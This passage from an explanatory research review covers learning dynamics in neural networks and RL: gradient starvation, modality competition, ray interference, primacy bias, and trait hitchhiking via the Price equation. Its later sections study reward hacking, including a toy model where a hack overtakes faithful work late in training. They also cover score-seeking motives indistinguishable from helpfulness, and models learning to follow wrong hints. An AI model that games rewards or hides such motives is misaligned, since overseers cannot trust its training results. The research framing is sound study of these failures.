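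Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn chess from it, or just learn to follow the arrows. Learning about the arrows does no harm in itself, but once the network follows them perfectly, it can learn almost nothing more from the book, even though the book still contains everything it needs to know about chess.

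### Starvation requires shared examples

One feature can hold back the learning of another only if both help with the same examples. In a special case of Pezeshki and colleagues' theory, each feature helps with just one example, and no other feature helps with that example. The trained network's response to a feature then depends only on that feature's own strength.

Learning to code first does not remove the gradient for learning refusals, because coding problems and refusals are mostly separate examples. A network that has mastered coding gets almost no gradient from a coding problem, but a harmful request it hasn't learned to refuse still has a low margin and a large gradient factor. Coding can still interfere with learning refusals in other ways, such as gradient conflict or limited capacity.

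Starvation is more likely within the safety data. Suppose a model has learned to recognize harmful requests by the word "bomb". With some illustrative margins, its training examples would look like this:

| Harmful request in the training data | Model's current response | Margin | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "bomb" | Confident refusal | 5 | 0.0067 |
| Avoids the word | Undecided | 0 | 0.5 |
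| Avoids the word and sounds innocent | Confident compliance | −3 | 0.95 |

If a model has learned to refuse any request that mentions bombs, training it on thousands more harmful requests that mention them would teach it very little about intent, because this shortcut already gives the right answer. Harmful requests that don't mention bombs, and harmless ones that do, would teach it much more because the shortcut gives the wrong answer. When developers worry that a shortcut will keep a model from learning intent, the share of training examples on which the shortcut fails matters more than the total amount of safety data.

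*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term "gradient starvation" more loosely to easy and hard tokens, arguing that common words use up training before the model learns the rare ones that matter. But each token is a separate prediction with its own gradient factor, so learning the easy ones does not by itself shrink the signal from the hard ones. The model may well learn hard tokens late, but their rarity or the optimizer would explain that better than gradient starvation in the original sense.

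### When pictures and text describe the same thing

Networks that take several types of input, called modalities, can easily meet the condition. In an online shop, a shirt's photograph and its listing title, "cotton shirt", indicate the same product category. By 2020, researchers had noticed that a network trained on two modalities sometimes did worse than the best network trained on one, even though it had more information.

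Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Modality Competition*, which analyzed a network that adds together the outputs of separate encoders, one for each modality. For each product category, the random starting weights give one encoder a slight lead, which widens quickly, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' attention network. Once the leading encoder can classify the examples, little gradient remains, so the other encoder stays near its starting point. The stronger modality's encoder usually takes the lead, but the weaker one's always has some chance of doing so.

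In the theory, the joint network's error rate is roughly a weighted average of the error rates of networks trained on each modality alone. For example, suppose that pictures are uninformative for 2% of products and titles for 6%, and that the joint network learns to use only pictures in half the categories and only titles in the other half. It then misclassifies about 4% of products, twice as many as a network trained only on pictures. A network that had learned to use both could classify almost all products correctly.

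Huang and colleagues also trained small transformers on data from about 600,000 real products. The best single-input network again beat the jointly trained one. To see what each encoder had learned in joint training, they froze it and trained a new classifier on its output. In a few categories, such as "fabric", the image encoder's accuracy was zero, although a network trained only on images had recognized some of those products. This is close to a controlled test of crowding-out, because both runs used the same images.

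Later work supported the general idea. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves, in a simplified setting, that joint training learns fewer features from each modality than separate training, and that combining separately trained networks can work better. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) still attributes the imbalance between modalities to training on one shared objective. It also cites a theoretical result that even temporary dominance by one modality can leave a lasting bias that adjusting the gradients does not fully correct.

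### When a rule has exceptions

An early behavior can also give the wrong answer on the examples that a later one needs. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), using eight drawings of bugs that differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature, such as the wings, was enough to sort six of the bugs correctly into good and bad. The other two were exceptions, and sorting them correctly required the other features as well.

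In one experiment, 63 small networks each trained for 240 trials on a mix of rule-following bugs and exceptions. Accuracy on the rule passed 60% after a median of 48 trials. Accuracy on the exceptions took 144 trials to do so, and in five networks it never did.

The threefold gap alone is weak evidence of crowding-out, because only a quarter of the trials showed an exception. The typical network passed the first mark after about 36 rule-following bugs and the second after about 36 exceptions. The five failures are also hard to interpret because training ended after 60 exceptions. Those networks may have been stuck, or they may just have needed more time.

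Better evidence comes from early in training, when accuracy on the exceptions fell below 50%, the level of random guessing, in all 63 networks. The low point averaged 34%. The exceptions' rarity can't explain this, because a network that hasn't learned anything relevant should stay near 50%. The networks were applying the rule to the exceptions and getting them wrong, so learning the rule had made them worse at the exceptions.

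Rubruck and colleagues trace the slow recovery to the hidden layer. While a network learns the rule, it comes to represent the bugs almost entirely by the one feature that the rule uses. The other features produce hardly any activity, so the weights that depend on them get only weak gradients, even when the error at the output is large. This isn't gradient starvation, because a confidently misclassified exception has a negative margin and therefore a gradient factor close to 1.

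Another group of networks saw the examples in a different order, starting with only rule-following bugs and ending with half exceptions. Their accuracy on exceptions first dropped to about 22%, then recovered. At the final test, it was 7.1 percentage points higher than in the networks trained on a constant mixture.

Rule accuracy fell as the exceptions recovered, and it ended 2.4 points lower than with the constant mixture. The researchers then gave all the networks another 48 trials with the original share of exceptions. The difference in rule accuracy disappeared, while accuracy on the exceptions was still 4.0 points higher. The networks therefore had room for both behaviors, and the loss on the rule had come from the recent mixture of examples.

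In a separate experiment, networks learned two tasks in sequence. Some first learned a rule based on one feature and others a rule that combined two, and then all learned the task with exceptions. At the end of training on a constant mixture, accuracy on exceptions was 70.8% for networks that had started with the one-feature rule and 73.8% for those that had started with the two-feature rule. Early reliance on a single feature therefore carried over to the new task, but its effect was small.

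### When skills develop side by side

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found that partly learned arithmetic skills can interfere with one another. They trained transformers with about 10 million parameters on tasks that divide neatly into smaller skills.

In one task, the model had to decide whether the first of two four-digit numbers was larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. It soon learned to compare the thousands digits. After about 200 training steps, it got worse at pairs such as 5293 and 4293, which differ only in that digit, because it was starting to learn when to answer "equal" and the three matching digits pointed to that answer. Later it could correctly judge both these pairs and pairs of equal numbers.

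Interference lasted longer when the model had to sort four numbers. It learned early to tell three-digit numbers from four-digit ones, then learned to rank the digits in all four positions at about the same time. Sometimes it combined parts of different numbers. For example, it might swap the last digits of 6589 and 6682, giving 6582 and 6689. These errors occurred in 6.63% of tests in which the hundreds and units digits gave opposite orders, and in 3.61% of tests in which they gave the same order. Both rates are averages over the last ten checkpoints, so the errors persisted to the end of training.

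The sorting result shows that learned skills can interfere with each other, but showing that one crowds out another would require a comparison model trained to rank only one digit position.

Removing an early-learned skill can prevent a model from learning later skills that depend on it, as happened with addition. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to add four numbers of up to three digits each. It learned the thousands digit of the sum first and worked down to the units, the reverse of how people are taught. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed near chance, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Much the same happened when they kept the correct answers but stopped training the model on the thousands digit. The order of learning was the same in a model ten times as large and in a pretrained model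 with a billion parameters.

### Late recovery and larger networks

In transformers, an early behavior can delay a later one through attention. To predict the next token, a transformer gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) shows that the gradient for a token's score is proportional to its weight. For example, a model completing a line of code may need to attend to a variable's definition but have already learned to attend to a semicolon. If the semicolon's score is 5 points higher, the definition has a weight of about 0.007, so the gradient for the definition's score is very small and the model is slow to shift its attention there.

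Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on artificial code. Gradients for variable names were weak at first, then rose sharply as the model finished learning punctuation and other surface patterns. When they blocked the gradients from those surface tokens, the model learned to track variables sooner. Removing the tokens from the data had the same effect, while adding noise to the gradients for variables slowed learning. This is good evidence that surface patterns delayed variable tracking in the small model, and that the delay ended without intervention.

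The evidence from a real language model is weaker. In Pythia-160M, the part of the gradient that would teach the model to follow such references was close to zero at first, spiked briefly around step 5,000, and rose steadily from about step 20,000. This is consistent with a temporary delay, but Zhao and Du did not retrain the model without the surface patterns, so something else may have caused the delay.

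Larger networks may also suffer less from competition. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments on models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, trained on text, images and audio. Much of the data for each modality came in separate examples, so starvation is unlikely to be the main problem, but the modalities still competed for the network's capacity. In the fitted formula, a modality that makes up 10% of the training data learns as if the model had only 66% of its parameters if the modality is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio.

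According to the formula, the damage shrinks as models grow. Making a model ten times as large cuts the capacity penalty by a little over half for text and audio and by about two-thirds for images. But Khandelwal and colleagues chose a formula in which the penalty has to shrink with size, so the shrinkage is partly an assumption. Still, the formula predicted most losses to within 2.6% in three runs they had not used to fit it, including one with a 12.6-billion-parameter model.

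The formula also includes a second kind of interference, which adding parameters does not reduce. For instance, image data makes each audio example less useful, which can be remedied with more audio data. Whether one type of data helps or interferes with another can also depend on the task. When two image tasks were fitted separately, text helped the models understand images but interfered with generating them.

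A large network may also develop separate parts for different kinds of data. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) examines a 13.5-billion-parameter model made of many small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Some of its 256 experts specialized in text and others in images, though none had been assigned to either. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such division in their models, which had 16 experts, so it does not always occur.

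Supervised training makes recovery more likely because it keeps showing the network correct answers for the later behavior, even if the network rarely produces them itself. This is how the networks in the bug experiment could recover from below-chance performance. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this exposure because the network learns from its own outputs. The network can enter winner-take-all regions, where one behavior improves while the others stall or get worse.

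## Why is crowding-out stronger in reinforcement learning?

RL trains a model on its own answers, so a behavior the model rarely shows gets little training. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for refusing a harmful request and 0 for complying, and the model answers each request eight times. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes a common update rule that makes answers scoring above the group's average more likely and those scoring below it less likely. If all eight answers comply, every score equals the average and the update is zero. A model that refuses 30% of the time gives a mixed group of answers, and so gets a nonzero update, on 94% of requests, compared with 8% for a model that refuses 1% of the time.

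In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practices the behaviors it already shows, which makes them more common. Supervised training lacks this feedback loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL failures, describes a run in which the model never succeeded at its task. The gradient was zero throughout, so the reward stayed flat. The checklist that came out of that failure starts with choosing a task at which the model already succeeds occasionally, which developers can check before RL begins.

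The loop alone only makes rare behaviors slow to learn. For crowding-out, another behavior also has to pull the shared parameters the other way.

### Two behaviors that share a parameter

Schaul and colleagues call this combination of feedback loop and gradient conflict "ray interference". Their toy model has two contexts and two actions, with a different action correct in each context. The contexts could be coding requests and harmful requests, and the actions helping and refusing. The parameter θ₁ affects the choice of action only for coding requests, and θ₂ only for harmful ones. A shared bias, θ₃, makes helping more likely in both.

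Let J₁ be the probability that the model helps with a coding request, and J₂ the probability that it refuses a harmful one. The function σ turns any number into a probability:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)

J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

A correct action earns a reward of 1, so J₁ and J₂ are also the average rewards. Their gradients are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1)

The dot product of the two arrows on the right is −1, and each has length √2, so the cosine is always −1/2. If training follows the sum of the gradients in very small steps, the probabilities change at these rates:

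dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

dJ₂/dt = 2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The second term, the damage from the other behavior, is the same in both equations.

Supervised training on the correct actions has the same cosine of −1/2, but each gradient has a factor of 1 − J instead of J(1 − J). The RL gradient therefore has an extra factor of J, the model's current success rate. For a behavior with a success rate of 10%, the RL gradient is a tenth the size of the supervised gradient.

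Suppose the model helps with half of the coding requests and refuses a tenth of the harmful ones. The rates of change are then:

| Training | Helping with coding (J₁ = 0.5) | Refusing harmful requests (J₂ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| RL, each behavior alone | +0.125 | +0.0162 |
| RL, both together | +0.1025 | −0.0063 |
| Supervised, each behavior alone | +0.25 | +0.162 |
| Supervised, both together | +0.025 | +0.117 |

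With reinforcement learning, refusals would improve if trained alone but get worse when trained with coding. With supervised training, refusals improve either way and catch up with coding, and most of the harm from the conflict is to coding instead. The two kinds of training run at different speeds, so the sizes of the numbers can be compared only within each kind.

### How a setback becomes a plateau

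A point like this one lies in a winner-take-all region. Performance on refusals falls whenever J₂(1 − J₂) is less than half of J₁(1 − J₁). When both success rates are low, this is roughly when J₂ is less than half of J₁. Schaul and colleagues calculate that about 59% of starting points near zero lie in such a region, if they are spread evenly in all directions.

Inside the region, the winning behavior improves until its gradient fades. By then the losing behavior is rarer than at the start, so its gradient is also tiny, and learning almost stops. If the model helped with 99% of coding requests and refused 1% of harmful ones, the sum of J₁ and J₂ would rise about 500 times more slowly than in the example above.

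Schaul and colleagues simulated many such runs from low starting performance. In 20% of the runs where the network learned from its own actions, the slope of the learning curve fell to 10⁻⁵ or less. Even a plateau with a slope of 10⁻⁴ makes a run about ten times as long as one where the network learns both behaviors at the same pace. The very flat plateaus disappeared when the behaviors had separate parameters, when the training data came from random actions, and when training was supervised. The pattern was the same in deeper and wider networks.

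The problem grew with the number of behaviors. With eight contexts, the model typically learned about three behaviors before the first plateau and then most of the others one by one, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this happens because the last behaviors have been getting worse for the longest time, and because a step toward a new behavior disturbs all the earlier ones, which then pull the parameters back.

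Supervised training has no plateaus in this model, but it does in others, such as the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analyzed. Schaul and colleagues point out that many deep RL systems learn complex tasks without visible plateaus, perhaps because the behaviors help each other or because common engineering tricks happen to reduce the interference.

In the toy model, replacing 10% of the model's choices with random ones keeps the gradient from vanishing. But there are only two actions, so a random choice is right half the time. A language model that picked words at random would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would need another way to find successes.

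### Easy problems can crowd out hard ones

Qu and colleagues looked for ray interference in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B. They collected 256 math problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts at each, then used RL to train it on them, either alone or mixed with easier problems. They also tried adding second copies of the hard problems, with the opening lines of a written solution as a hint. Where possible, the hint was just long enough for the model to succeed at least once. The test problems had no hints.

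| Problems used in RL | Hard problems solved in one try | Solved within 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| 256 hard with hints added, about 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

If the runs were equally long, the easy problems also left less practice time for the hard ones, which could explain part of the drop. But the hints restored performance without removing any easy problems, so a lack of successes to learn from was probably a large part of the cause. Rewarding the model for more varied word choices made its output increasingly random, and it solved no more hard problems than with ordinary RL.

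In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem and one easy one. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly with an unrelated easy problem than it did alone. The effect of a closely related easy problem is unclear, because the paper's text describes a slight speedup but a figure caption describes a slowdown.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar collapse. When a model's few successes come from a few problems, ordinary RL concentrates on those problems. Drawing answers from a modified version of the model whose successes are more varied can delay or prevent the collapse.

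Learning some problems can also make a model worse at others that it could already solve. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three small language models on about 40,000 math problems. On a test called Minerva, the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one try rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share it could solve within 256 tries fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Performance improved mostly on problems where a correct solution had been likely from the start, and tended to get worse on those where one had been unlikely. On another test, AIME 2024, however, the same model could solve more problems after training than before.

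Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for losing its old solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model now solved 30.4% of the Minerva problems in one try and 71.7% within 256 tries. Since they made both changes at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Another argument is that RL strengthens whatever answer a model already favors, even a wrong one. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) suggests that this feedback loop can entrench an error when the reward is based on the model's most common answer, but that an accurate reward can counteract it. Its main comparison includes 82 problems that a model had failed in all 32 attempts. Before RL, the model gave its favorite wrong answer to these problems 28% of the time. That share fell to 11% after RL that rewarded the true answer, but rose to 36% after RL that rewarded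 whichever answer the model gave most often.

### When early experience does lasting damage

Before the current language models, researchers had noticed that early experience could hold back an RL system. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn to control simulated robots and play video games. These systems store their past experience and train on it repeatedly. The researchers use "primacy bias" to mean overfitting to the first experiences in a way that damages later learning.

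In an extreme test, a four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and its network was updated on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. The robot still had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

After too many updates, a network can become unable to learn even from good data. Nikishin and colleagues tested whether bad data was to blame instead, since a clumsy robot may collect little worth learning from. They took another robot that had failed after too many updates and gave its stored experience to a freshly initialized network. The new network quickly learned to run well, which showed that the data was good enough. This differs from ray interference, where the rare behavior lacks useful examples.

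One remedy is to reset part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. On a set of robot control tasks, this raised a typical score from 501 to 656. The result may not carry over to language models, which are usually trained with RL on fresh answers rather than many times on old ones. Resetting a language model's last layers would also destroy much of what it learned in pretraining.

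### The likelier of two equally good answers

RL can crowd out a behavior even when that behavior earns full reward. In July 2026, the research group Geodesic published a toy model of this effect, in which the rich get richer. A model chooses among a few actions, each with its own adjustable score, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If action i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, and the average reward is r̄, an update changes its score in proportion to

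pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Two equally rewarded actions have the same value in the brackets, so the likelier one gets the larger update. It then becomes likelier still, and its next update is larger again. For two actions that share the highest reward r, the ratio of their probabilities changes according to

d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(r − r̄)

The right side is positive as long as p₁ is larger and the model sometimes does something worse. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that the ratio always grows.

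For example, suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 10% of the time, by drawing a diagram 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods always give the right answer. Once training has reduced the failure rate to 10%, the model uses algebra in 79% of its attempts and diagrams in 11%. Algebra was twice as common as diagrams at the start and is now about seven times as common, even though both methods earn the same reward.

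The effect depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the ratio of algebra to diagrams stays fixed with the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the model's probabilities. The model would then end up using algebra 60% of the time and diagrams 30% of the time, at the same failure rate.

Chance matters too, because real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. Suppose algebra and diagrams both start at 5%. In a group of eight answers, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of the two methods appears, and only that method gets reinforced. This small lead can grow. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same even starting point ended up with very different mixtures of the two actions. The outcomes varied more when groups were small and steps were large.

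### A better-paid hack can start out slowly

The same rule can hide a problem when the rewards are unequal. In Geodesic's second example, a model can either attempt a task faithfully or use a hack that earns the reward without doing the task. Faithful attempts succeed on 80% of the tasks, so they earn 0.8 on average, while the hack always earns 1.0.

Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance of a faithful attempt and a 5% chance of the hack, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.29. The updates are then

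Faithful attempt: 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.29) = 0.153

Hack: 0.05 × (1.0 − 0.29) ≈ 0.036

The faithful attempt gets more than four times the update although it earns less. If training follows the full gradient in small steps, the probabilities develop like this:

| Training time (arbitrary units) | Faithful attempt | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 10 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 100 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
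| 180 | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| 220 | 8% | 92% | under 1% |

The turning point comes when failures are so rare that the average reward reaches 0.8. A faithful attempt then earns no more than average, so its update falls to zero and then turns negative. The hack still earns 0.2 more than average, so it keeps growing. The hack's share had dipped to 3.5% around time 50, so developers who tracked it until time 100 would have had little reason to expect its later growth.

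In this model, a good starting point can delay the hack but not prevent it, as long as the hack has some chance of being tried. Random sampling makes the delay less reliable. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that led to faithful behavior under the full gradient sometimes led to the hack under random sampling, over the same length of training, when a few early samples happened to include it.

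Geodesic's researchers stress that such examples don't prove language models behave this way. Their toy model has one task, three actions and a separate score for each action. In a language model, an update to one answer also changes millions of others, and training covers many tasks. The toy model shows that these dynamics can follow from the basic RL rule, but we can't use it to estimate how strong they are in practice or how long a hack would take to dominate.

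### Which strategy wins in a language model

Language models often settle on one way of answering. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on math documents and several collections of solved problems, each with a recognizable format, such as short programs or ordinary text. After RL on grade-school math, nearly all of a model's answers used one format. The switch usually happened within the first pass through the training problems.

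RL usually settled on the format in which the model had been most accurate, but there were exceptions. One model with 150 million parameters started with 62% of its answers in one program format and 28% in another, and RL settled on the rarer one. When the researchers doubled the pretraining data for the more common format, the starting shares stayed about the same, but RL settled on the common format instead. The model had been more accurate in the other format, and overall accuracy fell. So neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy alone predicts which format RL will settle on.

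Which format became dominant also depended on model size. After pretraining on the same mixture, a smaller model came to answer in programs during reinforcement learning, while a model with a billion parameters switched to ordinary text. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model preserved some of the formats that otherwise disappeared, with little loss of accuracy.

Convergence can be harmful when the best strategy differs between training and use. Nguyen and colleagues saw a math model that had used both programs and ordinary text move almost entirely to text, which had been more accurate on the training problems. Programs had been more accurate on the Minerva test, so the model moved away from the better method for that test.

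### Motives that the reward cannot see

A reward usually depends on what a model does, regardless of the internal process that led to it. Geodesic gives the example of a model that could complete a coding task either to help the user or to get a high score. Both motives lead to the same behavior and the same reward in training, but they lead to different behavior in other situations.

Mathematically, the two motives are two equally rewarded actions, so the one that starts out stronger comes to dominate. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with different mixtures of motives had identical learning curves, and no test restricted to the training tasks could have told them apart. But only the runs in which the helpful motive started out stronger still behaved well in new situations.

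Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which researchers can watch this kind of selection. They wrote answers to simple multiple-choice science questions as two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly when a question is labeled A and declines to answer when it is labeled B. Bob does the opposite. Supervised training on these answers turned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, into a roughly even mixture of the two characters.

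The researchers then used RL to train the model on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model answered as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model had not lost the knowledge to answer them. Training on B questions instead led the model to answer as Bob, and accuracy on A questions fell to zero.

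The same thing happened in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version with 20 characters. It also happened without labels, when the characters differed in which of two ordinary question sets they answered. Another version used no names, and the model reasoned in either English or Chinese. It answered B questions correctly only when it reasoned in Chinese, and A questions only when it reasoned in English. RL on B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on those questions fell from 55% to 11%. Chinese was not rewarded directly, but it spread because it occurred together with correct answers on B questions. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of side effect in general terms.

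These experiments show that RL can select between whole patterns of behavior in a language model. They don't show how often ordinary models contain such patterns, because Barzdukas and colleagues put them there deliberately. The characters also represent rules for when to answer, not deeper motives.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can preserve more than one behavior when each suits different problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model two methods for artificial arithmetic problems. Working forward suits problems that ask for the result of a calculation, and working backward suits those that ask for the starting number. After supervised training, the model picked a method at random and solved about 80% of the problems. RL on harder problems of both kinds taught it to match the method to the problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95% on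 each kind. Results were nearly as good when only 10% of the RL problems suited working backward.

The results probably differ because this RL data rewarded each method on the problems it suited, whereas the Alice and Bob experiment never rewarded an answer to a question from the other set. Even a small share of training examples from a neglected situation might therefore keep RL from selecting against the right behavior there, though developers can only include situations they can foresee and reproduce.

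Barzdukas and colleagues illustrate that limit with questions labeled by year. They started with a model that mostly declined questions from after 2024. Two rarer patterns were answering questions up to 2025, which made up 15% of the training examples, and answering questions up to 2026, which made up 5%. RL on 2025 questions rewards these two patterns equally, and the likelier one rose to 81%. It could not have passed 75% if the ratio between them had stayed at three to one, so RL widened its lead, as the toy model predicts. A second round of RL, on 2026 questions, raised the other pattern to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because, by design, none of the patterns included answering them. Developers who update a model on recent tasks could face the same problem if its behavior depends on the date.

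## Can rewarding one behavior change another that is not rewarded?

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole answers, so unrewarded features of high-scoring answers tend to become more common too. Reasoning in Chinese spread this way in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. Selective breeding can have a similar effect. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

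*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity, such as flattery or the use of a particular method. The size of the change follows from the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

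### The Price equation

Give each possible output a trait score s. For a yes-or-no trait, s is 1 if the output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the output's probability before an update and p′ its probability afterward. The trait's average level before the update is

T = Σ p s

where the sum runs over all outputs. The update multiplies each output's probability by a factor w = p′/p. Since the new probabilities still add up to 1, the average factor, E[w], is also 1. (E stands for an average over the model's outputs before the update.)

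If each output keeps its score, the new trait level is Σ p w s, or E[ws]. The change is therefore

ΔT = E[ws] − E[s] = E[ws] − E[w] E[s] = Cov(w, s)

The middle step uses E[w] = 1, and the last step is the definition of covariance. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to get larger factors.

For example, suppose 20% of outputs show a trait, and an update multiplies the probability of those outputs by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. Then E[ws] is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and E[s] is 0.2, so the covariance is 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.04, and the trait rises from 20% to 24% of outputs.

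Rewarding something else can easily produce these factors. Suppose the model answers half of its questions correctly, and the update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.4 and that of every wrong answer by 0.6. Suppose also that the trait appears in 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Answer | Share before | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the trait | 15% | 1.4 | 21% |
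| Correct, without it | 35% | 1.4 | 49% |
| Wrong, with the trait | 5% | 0.6 | 3% |
| Wrong, without it | 45% | 0.6 | 27% |

The trait again rises from 20% to 24%, only because it is more common among correct answers, all of which the update treats alike.

For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance equals T(1 − T) times the difference between the average factors of outputs with and without the trait, where T is the share of outputs that show it. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04. If 1% of outputs had shown the trait, the same difference would have raised its share by about a quarter of a percentage point. A trait that no output shows can't spread this way.

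### When the score itself changes

If the update also changes an output's score, by Δs, the full equation is

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs]

The first term is called selection and the second is called transmission. The transmission term is zero for a property of the text, because a flattering answer is flattering no matter which checkpoint wrote it. It may not be zero for a property of the model's internal activity, since an updated model can process the same text differently.

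The same split can separate choosing better methods from getting better at them. Suppose a model uses algebra on half of its problems and gets 80% of those right, and guesses on the other half and gets 20% right. After RL, it uses algebra on 70% of problems and gets 85% of those right, while its guesses are still right 20% of the time. Accuracy rises from 50% to 65.5%. Of that 15.5-point gain, 12 points come from using algebra more often (selection) and 3.5 from getting better at it (transmission).

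Some evidence suggests that language models often gain more from changing which methods they use than from getting better at each one. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the success rates of individual reasoning patterns stay fairly stable during RL while their frequencies shift. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that better use of each method sometimes contributed less than choosing between methods. Developers can also use this distinction to steer training. *PRICE-RL* (2026), an algorithm for designing biological sequences, separates updates that favor variants the model already produces from updates that move it toward new ones, and controls the balance between the two.

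### Rising with success, falling with failure

A trait can also become rarer because it appears more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. If the trait in the table had appeared in 10% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the same update would have lowered it from 20% to 16%. Soubki and colleagues call this negative hitchhiking. For example, if a model admits uncertainty more often when it is wrong, rewarding correct answers would make such admissions rarer.

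That decline can be harmless. In the example, the model would still admit uncertainty in 30% of its remaining wrong answers, and admissions would be rarer overall only because it made fewer mistakes. It is more worrying if admissions also become rarer among the wrong answers, which could happen if the grader gives a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to measure the trait separately in correct and wrong answers.

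A trait that declines during training is crowded out, in the strict sense, only if some of the training data teaches it. Suppose safety examples alone would raise the rate at which a model admits uncertainty by 3 percentage points per update, and math problems alone would lower it by 4. The effects of small updates roughly add up, so training on both lowers the rate by about 1 point per update, and the math problems crowd out the trait. If none of the examples taught the trait, its decline would be forgetting.

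Negative hitchhiking is closely related to gradient conflict. If J is the average reward and an update takes a small step of size η along its gradient, the covariance is approximately

Cov(w, s) ≈ η (∇J · ∇T)

where ∇T is the trait's gradient, so the covariance is negative when the two gradients conflict.

Soubki and colleagues tested whether rewards could make an unrewarded trait more or less common, using a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. An answer's chance of a reward depended only on its hidden quality. In some versions the trait was more common among good answers, and in others it was more common among bad ones. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common in the first case and less common in the second, and the Price equation reproduced these changes over time.

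Unlike a neural network, the simulated model shared no parameters between prompts. In a network, a trait can also spread to prompts where it is never rewarded.

### Following wrong hints

Rewarding one behavior changed another that was not rewarded when Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. A question might be to calculate (36 + 22) × 6, with 348 as option D and a hint that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right and trained a control without hints. They ran each condition three times with different random seeds, for 100 updates per run.

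They then tested the models on 512 questions, each shown with two different wrong hints. Suppose a model chose option A 90% of the time when the hint was A, but only 5% of the time when the hint was B. The hint would then have raised the share of A answers by 85 percentage points. By the end of training, some models followed almost every wrong hint:

| Training hints that were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
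|---|---|
| No hints given | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

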